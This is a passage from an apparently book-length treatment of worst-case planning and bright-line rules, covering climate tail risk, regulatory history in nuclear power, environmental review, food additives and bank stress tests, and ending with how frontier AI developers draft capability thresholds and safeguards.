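*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains why a fat tail might be the right description of what people know. With few observations, scientists are unsure both which outcome will occur and how widely the possible outcomes are spread. When they average over the possible spreads, the wide ones contribute most of the extreme outcomes and fatten the tail. If each further loss also hurts more as people approach destitution, a standard assumption about welfare, the expected loss can be infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Climate economists had argued mainly about discounting, the practice of giving less weight to losses further in the future, but Weitzman concluded that uncertainty about the tail can easily matter more.

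In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution is important but found that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. For example, a ceiling on the possible loss makes the total finite. In the example above, the sum stops at 40 with a ceiling of 10 million and at 70 with a ceiling of 10 billion. A calculation is possible again, but the answer depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his approach.

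The basic idea gives a planner a reason to study the tail first, but it helps less in choosing an option. If open sale and sale with safeguards both have infinite expected losses, expected value cannot rank them, even though sale with safeguards is plainly better. A fat tail also doesn't justify using maximin, which ignores probability, because the argument depends on how fast probabilities fall as losses grow.

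The philosopher Lara Buchak offers another way to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Her paper *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two attitudes that might support the precautionary principle. One is a dislike of unknown probabilities, as in Ellsberg's urns. The other is risk-avoidance, which means caring more about a gamble's worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation, and that it can also support views that give worst cases more weight but not all of it.

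The solvent firm could put this into practice by starting from an option's worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring makes the improvements count for less than they would in an ordinary average:

open sale: −10,000 + 0.999² × 9,950 + 0.9² × 150 ≈ 52

with safeguards: −2,000 + 0.999² × 2,040 + 0.9² × 40 ≈ 68

The firm sells with safeguards, even though it accepts every probability in the table and expected value narrowly favours open sale. It does not have to withhold the product, because a small chance of catastrophe still gets only a small weight. But someone must decide how much extra weight to give the worse outcomes, and squaring is only one option.

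### Deciding before the case arises

The case for bright lines starts from how much work it takes to make decisions. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defined the difference by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write because someone has to find the right answer in advance, but standards usually take more work to use because drivers, lawyers and judges have to find it each time.

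Suppose a detailed rule costs €500,000 to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a loose standard costs €50,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 50 cases. For a hazard that will come up twice in a century, most of the money spent on a detailed rule would be wasted. But writing the rule early has another advantage, as Kaplow pointed out: people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to act on it. This matters a great deal when the harm is irreversible, since a court that finds a dam unreasonably weak after it has burst can only award damages.

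*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a different reason for binding decision-makers, one that applies even when they are competent and well-meaning. It uses the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose the owners would gain 30 by building there, floods would do 150 of damage to unprotected houses, and a levee would cost the public 100. Once the houses are there, a government free to decide will build the levee, because spending 100 to avoid 150 of damage is sensible. The owners foresee this, so they build. They gain 30 and the public pays 100, which leaves society 70 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the owners knew that the government would never build a levee, they would not risk 150 of damage to gain 30.

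The government acts sensibly at each step and still ends up with a bad result, because other people plan around what it will do. The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004) calls this time consistency problem the article's key insight. The solvent firm could face the same problem. If its suppliers expect it to sell the solvent whatever the safety tests find, they will build their factories before the results are in. Withholding the solvent would then bankrupt them, giving the firm a good reason to sell that it would not have had if they had waited.

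A rule can be more flexible than a flat refusal. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) contrasts a rule of no flood relief under any circumstances with one that sets out different responses to different circumstances. Both rules constrain the government in advance. In the terms used for Dutch levees, the first resembles a floor and the second a series of triggers.

A bright-line rule doesn't work if people expect the government to change it. Once people have built houses on a flood plain, repealing a ban on levees looks as sensible as building a levee would have looked without the ban. A bright line therefore needs something that makes it hard to abandon, such as a statute, a court or an outside body with the power to enforce it. A company that sets its own limit can also rewrite it, as some AI developers have done. Publishing the limit helps a little, because outsiders can then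 see when it changes.

Bright lines also help officials resist ordinary pressure. When a product is ready for sale, the managers and workers who would lose from a delay can speak up, while nobody yet knows whom an accident would harm. An official with a fixed limit can refuse without winning an argument about costs. The official's decision is also easier to audit, because an inspector only has to compare one measurement with the limit, rather than examine every probability and valuation in an expected-value calculation. This advantage shrinks when the limit is on a probability, as it did for the two engineers who disagreed about the flood wall.

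### Where a simple line goes wrong

A speed limit of 50 stops a careful driver from doing 55 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog. Lawyers call the rule over-inclusive in the first case and under-inclusive in the second. The 1 per cent limit on the solvent had both faults. It blocked open sale over a minor accident and allowed sale with safeguards however much harm a catastrophe might do.

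Kaplow replies that people confuse when to give a law its content with how detailed to make it. A rule written in advance can exempt ambulances and set lower speed limits for fog, while a judge deciding afterwards may use a crude test. Simple rules fit badly because they leave out such details. Each exception makes a rule fit better, but it also costs money to write and gives people something to argue about, so a legislator who wants a rule that resists pressure has to accept that it will fit some cases badly.

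Gaming is harder to prevent, and the solvent firm could get open sale approved just by making accidents cheaper. Discretion does not remove the problem, because a firm that knows its costs better than the regulator does can exaggerate them when it asks for leniency. But with a fixed number, the firm knows exactly how much it has to change. A regulator can respond by limiting several quantities, which makes it harder to meet the letter of the rule without reducing the danger.

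A single threshold also treats a small breach the same as an enormous one. Regulators can address this by setting several thresholds with increasingly strict responses, or by capping expected shortfall, but either change makes the rule more complex and harder to audit.

### Small risks that add up

Firms can also stay under a limit by dividing a large risk into small ones. Philosophers came across this problem while discussing absolute prohibitions, such as one against killing innocent people. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked what such a prohibition implies for someone who does not know whether an act would break it.

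Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers. If any chance of breaking the prohibition is too much, almost everything is forbidden, since nearly every act has some chance of killing someone. If only certainty counts, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer is a limit on the probability, which is a bright line like the regulator's. The number can seem arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why an act should be entirely acceptable at a probability of 0.27 and strictly forbidden at 0.28. A regulator can accept that, because a line has to go somewhere, but the way risks accumulate is a bigger problem.

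In Jackson and Smith's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts it, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. He believes that he may shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and he is not sure whether either skier means any harm. If each has an independent probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is:

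1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

If the limit is 1 per cent and p is 0.9 per cent, the shooter may shoot either skier but not both, because shooting both has about a 1.8 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. If he judges the shots separately, he may fire twice but may not kill both skiers with a single bullet, which seems absurd.

The same arithmetic applies to a regulator who approves ten products, each with an independent 0.9 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Every product passes the 1 per cent limit. The probability of at least one disaster is:

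1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰ ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 per cent

It matters whether the products fail independently. If all ten share one hidden defect and fail together, the probability of any disaster is still 0.9 per cent, but ten disasters happen at once. A regulator therefore needs to know what the products have in common as well as how risky each one is.

The regulator could fix this by applying the limit to the whole programme. If all ten products together may carry at most a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, each may carry only about 0.1 per cent. The solvent with safeguards would just qualify, because ten products at 0.1 per cent carry about 0.996 per cent together. An eleventh identical product would bring the total to 1.09 per cent, so the regulator would have to refuse it only because it came last, and give up 73.96 in expected benefit.

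A total limit also requires someone to define the programme it covers. A limit on each firm lets a firm double its allowance by splitting in two, while a limit on the whole industry may leave nothing for a careful newcomer because older firms have used it up. Huemer illustrates the problem with criminal trials. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions at just under that risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would be above 99.99 per cent, so a total limit would forbid the whole system. If each juror had a personal allowance instead, the standard of proof would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

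Another proposal, made by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch in 2008, is to limit each individual's chance of being wronged. The Dutch limit on each person's yearly chance of dying in a flood has this form, and it works well when a hazard threatens many people separately. Huemer objects with an example in which the limit is 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant faces only a 10 per cent chance of death, so the rule permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the man. Besides the individual limit, the flood standards in Dutch law also take account of the total damage from a flood.

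Huemer prefers to drop absolute limits and give each possible wrong a large but finite weight, multiplied by its probability. If a disaster counts as a loss of 10,000, a 0.9 per cent chance of one counts as 90, and ten such chances count as 900 whether the regulator considers them separately or together. This removes the paradox, but without an absolute limit the regulator must again weigh harms against benefits in every case, and a large enough gain to the firm can outweigh any risk. For a programme so large that some accidents are almost certain, a limit on the expected number of accidents is a workable compromise, since expected numbers also add up. Where even one disaster would be intolerable, the regulator needs a limit on the total probability and has to accept that some harmless projects will be refused.

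### Conditions that favour each rule

If the probabilities are sound, the losses bearable and the decision-maker reliable, neither rule has much to offer over expected value. Worst-case planning is easier to defend when:

- the plausible probabilities are so far apart that they support different choices;
- the cautious option gives up little that people value;
- another option could lead to a loss from which people could not recover;
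- planners have looked for the worst realistic outcome of every option, including doing nothing.

A bright line is easier to defend when:

- similar cases will come up often, or a judgement after the event would come too late;
- the person deciding will be under pressure, or other people will act on the expectation that the person will give way;
- an outsider can measure whether someone has crossed the line;
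- someone other than the person it binds can enforce it;
- the limit takes account of how many times people will run the risk.

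## What regulators learned from using both

Regulators have tried worst-case plans and bright lines on reactors, public works, food and banks, and in every case someone later had to fix the rule. Nuclear engineers planned for worst cases that turned out to be too mild. Environmental officials had to describe possible disasters without an agreed stopping point. A ban on carcinogens in food stayed the same while laboratory tests became far more sensitive. Bank supervisors now use a worst case to set a bright line, but they still disagree about how bad that case should be.

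### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission what would happen in the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident its engineers thought could occur. According to the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applicants varied widely in how much radioactive material they assumed would escape and what dose they proposed to accept. Two companies with similar reactors could therefore reach very different answers when planning for the worst case.

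In 1962 the commission wrote the exercise into a rule, although some of its own people worried that it was too early to fix criteria for such a young industry. An applicant assumed a large release from a melted core into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and calculated how much would leak into the air. The applicant then had to show that someone standing at the site boundary for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, about 80 times what an American gets from natural sources in a year. The rule used a worst case to set the size of the release and a bright line to set the acceptable dose.

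Engineers came to call the accidents used in such calculations design-basis accidents. A plant's safety systems must keep the damage within set limits in each of them, and designers could largely ignore anything worse. The NRC uses the term "severe accident" for events beyond the design basis that do substantial damage to the core, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. The 1962 calculation had assumed that the containment would stay intact. A few years later utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and the commission's advisers realised that a melted core might break through the containment. The commission responded by demanding better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

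F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the alternative he proposed in 1967, which was to examine the whole range of accidents with their probabilities and consequences. He drew a curve that set the largest acceptable release of radioactive iodine for each probability. The curve was still a bright line, but engineers could no longer dismiss an accident as incredible without showing how improbable it was.

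That required probabilities for accidents that had never happened. Engineers got them from fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. An illustration from 1963 used a household water heater. Suppose the heater bursts only if its thermostat sticks and its relief valve jams, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the two fail independently, the chance of a burst is:

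1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

If scale from hard water clogs both parts at once, the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) applied this method to two American plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe, the accident designers had prepared for most carefully. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the team had understated the uncertainty in its figures, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors partly melted a core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This was the kind of accident the study had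 rated a greater risk than a large pipe break, though its probability estimates may have been poor.

Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the NRC's safety goals to the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island. Under the goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer. An American's chance of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives a limit for prompt deaths from reactor accidents of:

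0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Engineers find it hard to trace how a design choice affects a neighbour's risk of death, so the NRC also adopted a benchmark for damage to the reactor itself. The core-damage frequency, the yearly chance that a reactor's core suffers serious damage, should be below 1 in 10,000. If 100 reactors were all exactly at this benchmark, there would be one core-damage accident per century on average, and about a 33 per cent chance of at least one in 40 years.

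The NRC never made these figures strict bright lines. Travers notes that the policy statement was not a regulation, although it influenced how the agency decided whether to order changes at existing plants. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), NRC staff discussed raising the core-damage figure from a "subsidiary objective" to a fundamental goal, and in 2000 officials were still debating how much higher a "goal" ranked than an "objective". The debate mattered in practice because a plant with a very strong containment could meet both health goals even if its core was quite likely to melt, and only a separate limit on core damage would rule that out.

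Estimating probabilities helps only if analysts include the right events. The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, received its permit in 1966 with a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on a 1960 wave from Chile. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. On 11 March 2011, the water reached about 14 to 15 metres, at a site where four of the six reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The flood disabled emergency generators and switchboards that were supposed to fail independently, and three reactor cores melted.

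The credible worst case had been set too low, and the company had already seen evidence of this. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a great earthquake off Fukushima, like one recorded further north, could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked for more research and did not build new defences. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, was hit by a wave of about 13 metres and shut down safely. Its builders had placed it almost 15 metres above the sea, far higher than their own tsunami estimate required, and this margin protected the plant even though the estimate was wrong.

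Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The new regulator requires each plant to prepare for a tsunami larger than any in the historical record and for accidents beyond the design basis. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactors after any extreme event. Operators can use this equipment even if the design basis is wrong, for example about the height of a tsunami.

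### Environmental review

Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or approve a major project. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote a rule for cases where important information was missing. The agency first had to try to get it. If that would cost too much, or if science could not yet provide it, the agency had to describe the worst case, say how likely it was, and weigh the need for the project against the risk.

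This duty was weaker than maximin, because an agency that had described a catastrophe could still approve the project. But the council had not settled how bad the worst case had to be. In 1983 a federal appeals court found that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which wanted to permit a deep-water port in Galveston Bay, should have considered a supertanker losing its entire cargo of oil there. A total spill was a recognisable accident, but with other projects, such as spraying forests with herbicides whose long-term effects nobody had studied, opponents could always propose something worse than the agency had described and ask a judge to order more analysis.

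The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) gave this as its reason for proposing to withdraw the rule. It was concerned that worst-case analysis had led courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", under which an impact statement needs to cover only what would help someone make a sensible decision. The final rule of the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the worst case with four tasks. An agency had to:

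- state that information was incomplete or unavailable;
- explain why the information mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
- evaluate the likely effects using methods that scientists generally accept.

The review still covered unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible evidence and not based on "pure conjecture". The planners of an oil port would still have to consider the loss of a full tanker, because tankers had broken up elsewhere. They could leave out the permanent loss of all fish in the Gulf of Mexico unless someone had evidence that a spill could cause it.

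Critics of the change pointed out that much of the pressure for it had come from agencies and businesses that wanted to build. The appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analyses even after 1986. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) explains that the court had held that the duty came from the statute, so the council could not remove it by changing a regulation. The Supreme Court took up two of these cases. One, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, concerned a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State and its uncertain effects on a herd of mule deer.

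In May 1989 the justices ruled unanimously that the statute did not require a worst-case analysis. They thought the council had good reason to change its rule, because attention to highly speculative harms could distort an agency's decision. They also held that the statute only requires agencies to study a project's effects properly and does not forbid them from then making an unwise choice.

The 1978 rule's mistake was that it allowed unlimited speculation. Its 1986 replacement had a less obvious weakness, because agencies could summarise only the evidence that somebody had gathered. There is little credible evidence of harm from a new chemical that nobody has tested, and the worst-case rule had been meant for exactly that situation. The requirement to disclose missing information helped somewhat, since readers could see the gap. The 1986 text is no longer in force, because in 2025 the council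 withdrew all its regulations under the statute and left agencies to rely on their own procedures, but the Supreme Court's reading of the law still stands.

### Food additives

Under the Delaney Clause, part of American food law since 1958, no additive is considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. An official who finds that an additive causes tumours in rats may not consider how small the dose is in food, how many people might fall ill or what the additive is good for. When the clause was passed, scientists could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a complete ban was a reasonable response.

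Regulators can enforce a limit of zero only down to the smallest amount a laboratory can detect. An industry speaker in Food Safety Magazine's *Dealing with Pesticide Residues on Foods* recalls that chemists measured in parts per million when Congress passed the clause, and that their methods later became much more sensitive. Suppose a jar of tomato paste contains 50 parts per billion of a carcinogenic fungicide. A chemist who can't detect less than one part per million finds nothing, so the paste is legal. When her successor can detect one part per billion, he has to report the fungicide, and the paste becomes illegal although it is no more dangerous.

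The clause applied to pesticides indirectly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh the benefits to farmers when it set limits for residues on raw crops. But if processing concentrated a residue above the limit for the raw crop, the law treated the residue as an additive. The National Academies' 1987 report *Regulating Pesticides in Food* gives the example of benomyl, a fungicide that becomes concentrated in tomato products. As the National Academies described the EPA's policy, a carcinogenic pesticide that failed the test in processed food also lost its approval for the raw crop. The agency then had to refuse to register it for that use, so a residue in ketchup could keep a new pesticide off fresh tomatoes.

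The clause sometimes favored the riskier pesticide. An older pesticide with a larger cancer risk could stay on crops that nobody processed, while a safer new one was rejected because a trace of it remained in a sauce. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the campaign group EWG, estimates that the clause directly affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. But a farmer who lost one of those uses might switch to something more harmful.

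The EPA tried to relax the zero-risk rule on its own by accepting a "negligible risk", which the agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson describe as generally one additional case of cancer per million people over a 70-year life. In a country of 250 million, with everyone exposed at the limit, that would mean about 250 extra cases in 70 years, or fewer than four a year. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the policy because Congress had made no exception for small risks. The lack of exceptions had protected the clause from lobbying, but it also meant that only Congress, not the EPA, could update the rule.

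Congress did so in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to none. Residues on raw and processed food must now meet the same standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", as quoted in EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. The agency must also count exposure through drinking water and other everyday sources, and combine the effects of pesticides that poison the body in the same way. These duties are meant to keep small permitted risks from adding up, a problem the zero limit had avoided.

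Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* calls the 1996 law a partial solution. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that additives other than pesticide residues remain under the zero limit. A similar clause from 1960 covers food colours, and the Food and Drug Administration used it in January 2025 to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3. The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that, according to the agency, does not occur in humans. Manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove it from food.

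The clause is an example of a bright-line rule that stayed in force after the science behind it was outdated, but Red No. 3 also shows that regulators can be slow to enforce a strict rule. The agency banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 on the same evidence from rats, then allowed it in food for another 35 years. Defenders of the clause can fairly reply that officials who took so long to apply a rule that gave them no discretion would hardly have acted faster with more discretion.

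### Banking

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before depositors and other lenders lost any. Supervisors compare it with the bank's assets, counting risky loans in full and very safe ones, such as government bonds, for little or nothing:

capital ratio = shareholders' capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

For many years regulators relied mainly on minimum capital ratios. Several banks that failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis had reported capital above the minimum, because the ratio reflects losses a bank has already recorded and a recession brings new ones. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr recalled in a speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements that by the autumn of 2008 there was a broad lack of confidence in the banking system as large banks faced questions about their exposure to losses.

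In 2009 American supervisors began to run stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve writes the scenario and uses models to combine it with detailed data from each bank, projecting losses, income and capital over the following two years (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the 2026 scenario, published in February, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property loses 39 per cent of its value. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to financial markets, and some must absorb the default of their largest trading partner.

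According to the Federal Reserve, the 32 banks in the test together lost nearly $708 billion in the scenario. Their average capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8 per cent to about 11.2 per cent, because income made up for much of the loss.

The Fed turns each bank's result into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, but at least 2.5 per cent

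The formula counts dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. For example, a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and $12 billion in capital. In the scenario it loses $7 billion and earns $4 billion, so its ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent. It plans to pay $0.6 billion in dividends. Its buffer is therefore 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 per cent, which the Fed adds to the minimum of 4.5 per cent for a total of 8.1 per cent. If the bank entered such a recession with exactly 8.1 per cent and paid its dividends, it would end at the 4.5 per cent minimum.

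The Fed thus uses a worst case to set a bright line. Much like the Dutch levee standards, the rule has a trigger set above a minimum. A bank whose capital ratio falls below 8.1 per cent faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, which tighten as the ratio falls further. Below 4.5 per cent, it breaches the minimum requirement.

The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the current capital requirements for 33 banks. Banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system also carry a surcharge. The table shows the requirements for five of the 33 banks, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

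| | Minimum | Stress buffer | Surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Capital One | 4.5 | 4.5 | none | 9.0 |
| U.S. Bancorp | 4.5 | 2.6 | none | 7.1 |
| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 4.5 | 11.5 | none | 16.0 |

Fourteen of the 33 have a buffer of exactly 2.5 per cent. Two of these have not yet received a buffer based on a test. For most of the other 12, the fixed lower limit probably matters more than the scenario, and a slightly harsher recession would not change what they have to hold.

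The Federal Reserve reported in December 2024 that large banks in its stress test had more than doubled their capital since the test began. Supervisors also tightened the ordinary capital rules in those years, so not all of the increase is due to the test. The scenario also doesn't cover every way a bank can fail. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet required to take the Fed's test, and the Fed's main scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates.

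According to RegReport's *Fed's top supervisor backs ‘multiple exploratory scenarios’ in revamp of stress testing* (2023), Barr, then in charge of supervision, listed the stress test's limits that October. It used a single recession, driven by bad loans, and a single market shock. Its models relied on historical data, which might be a poor guide to a pandemic or a change in technology. He wanted several exploratory scenarios alongside the main one. In banking, then, both tools set the credible worst case too low. The minimum ratio was a line drawn without enough regard to future losses, and the stress test that supplemented it can still leave out the crisis that occurs.

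Recent changes to the stress tests have mostly concerned openness and stability. Banks had complained that their capital requirements jumped from year to year because of models they could not examine. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. Barr (2025) voted against this, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game the test and that it would become an "ossified exercise". A bank that knows the models can move its money into assets for which they project low losses, without becoming safer.

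In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers in place until 2027. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as head of supervision, said that public comments would give the Fed a chance to correct its models before setting new ones. Barr's published dissent objected to freezing the buffers at outdated levels when new results would soon be available. The June test therefore did not change how much capital any bank must hold.

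The Fed's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the changes. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes together to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, with little effect on total capital.

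Averaging makes planning easier but slows the response to bad news. If a bank's projected fall rises from 3 to 5 percentage points in a year, the old method would add the full 2 points to its buffer at once, while the new one would add 1 point and leave the rest for the following year. Barr dissented again, arguing that the test would no longer be an effective measure of whether the largest banks had enough capital. The Fed estimates that total capital will barely change, but this does not address his main concern, because banks need time to learn how to use the published models to their advantage.

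## Writing a capability threshold for a frontier AI model

A bank supervisor can study past recessions when setting a capital requirement, but someone writing a safety rule for a frontier AI model has no such record and may have to write the rule before the model exists. The developer can make an if-then commitment to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

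People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year can support it because it would soon require safeguards, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive can support it because they expect developers to pay for little more than some tests. The rule also helps a developer plan. If its forecasters expect a model to reach the threshold in two years, its security team can aim to have the safeguards ready by then.

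### Drafting the rule

Karnofsky worked through one example, the fear that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so let many more people make them. The table splits his commitment into the parts an author has to write.

| Part | What the author must settle | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause which harm, and by what steps | People without expertise build a weapon of mass destruction with a model's advice |
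| Capability threshold | Which ability would make that possible | Advice good enough to give them a substantial chance of success |
| Test | What evidence would show that a model is close | Questions and laboratory tasks easier than the real thing |
| Safeguards | What must be in place | Determined users cannot get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model |
| Fallback | What happens if the safeguards are not ready | The developer does not release or even store the model |

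Writing a threshold starts with a threat model because few abilities are dangerous in themselves. A model that knows a great deal of biology can help someone develop a vaccine as well as a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two methods used by analysts at the forum's members, which include Google, Meta and OpenAI. They start from a catastrophe and ask what help an attacker would need, and they start from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them.

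This stage rules out most possible harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to it, testers can measure the ability behind it, and people could not already cause the same harm without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Three areas met all these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

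Next, the author describes the ability, which should remove a real obstacle, because a model that helps only with steps anyone can manage adds little danger. Karnofsky's wording still doesn't specify what probability counts as "a substantial chance". If the phrase means 50 per cent, far fewer models will cross the threshold than if it means 5 per cent.

Nobody can test that ability directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers can attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real steps. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat service, which shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts for later tests. Most often, testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is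 unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that answers every question might be a poor adviser too. Once models pass the easy tests, the developer has to find harder ones or adopt the safeguards without knowing whether it needs them.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. When a model crosses this bright line, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can order a deeper study. The group then judges whether the model has reached the threshold, based on the "totality of available evidence".

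The safeguards have to cover two ways around a model's refusals. Users can jailbreak the model by finding wordings that get it to help anyway, and anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore requires protection against both misuse and theft at the level it calls High. Before it uses a model with High cyber abilities widely in-house, it also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

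An author can describe a safeguard as a measure, such as training the model to refuse, or as a result, such as skilled attackers trying and failing to get dangerous advice. Karnofsky's example uses results. Results are harder to meet in name only, and they stay relevant when attackers invent new methods, but checking them requires testers who can attack the model skillfully.

The fallback determines whether the commitment requires the developer to give anything up. Since Karnofsky's developer is not allowed even to store an unprotected model, it would probably have to pause once tests gave warning signs, before the model reached the threshold. OpenAI does not release a High-level model until its safeguards are sufficient. At the more dangerous Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.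 OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has some control over how long the halt lasts.

### How three developers word the line

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and two early 2026 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table paraphrases the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

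| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole production work without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
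| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, upper level | Significantly helps groups such as expert-backed teams to do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | None |

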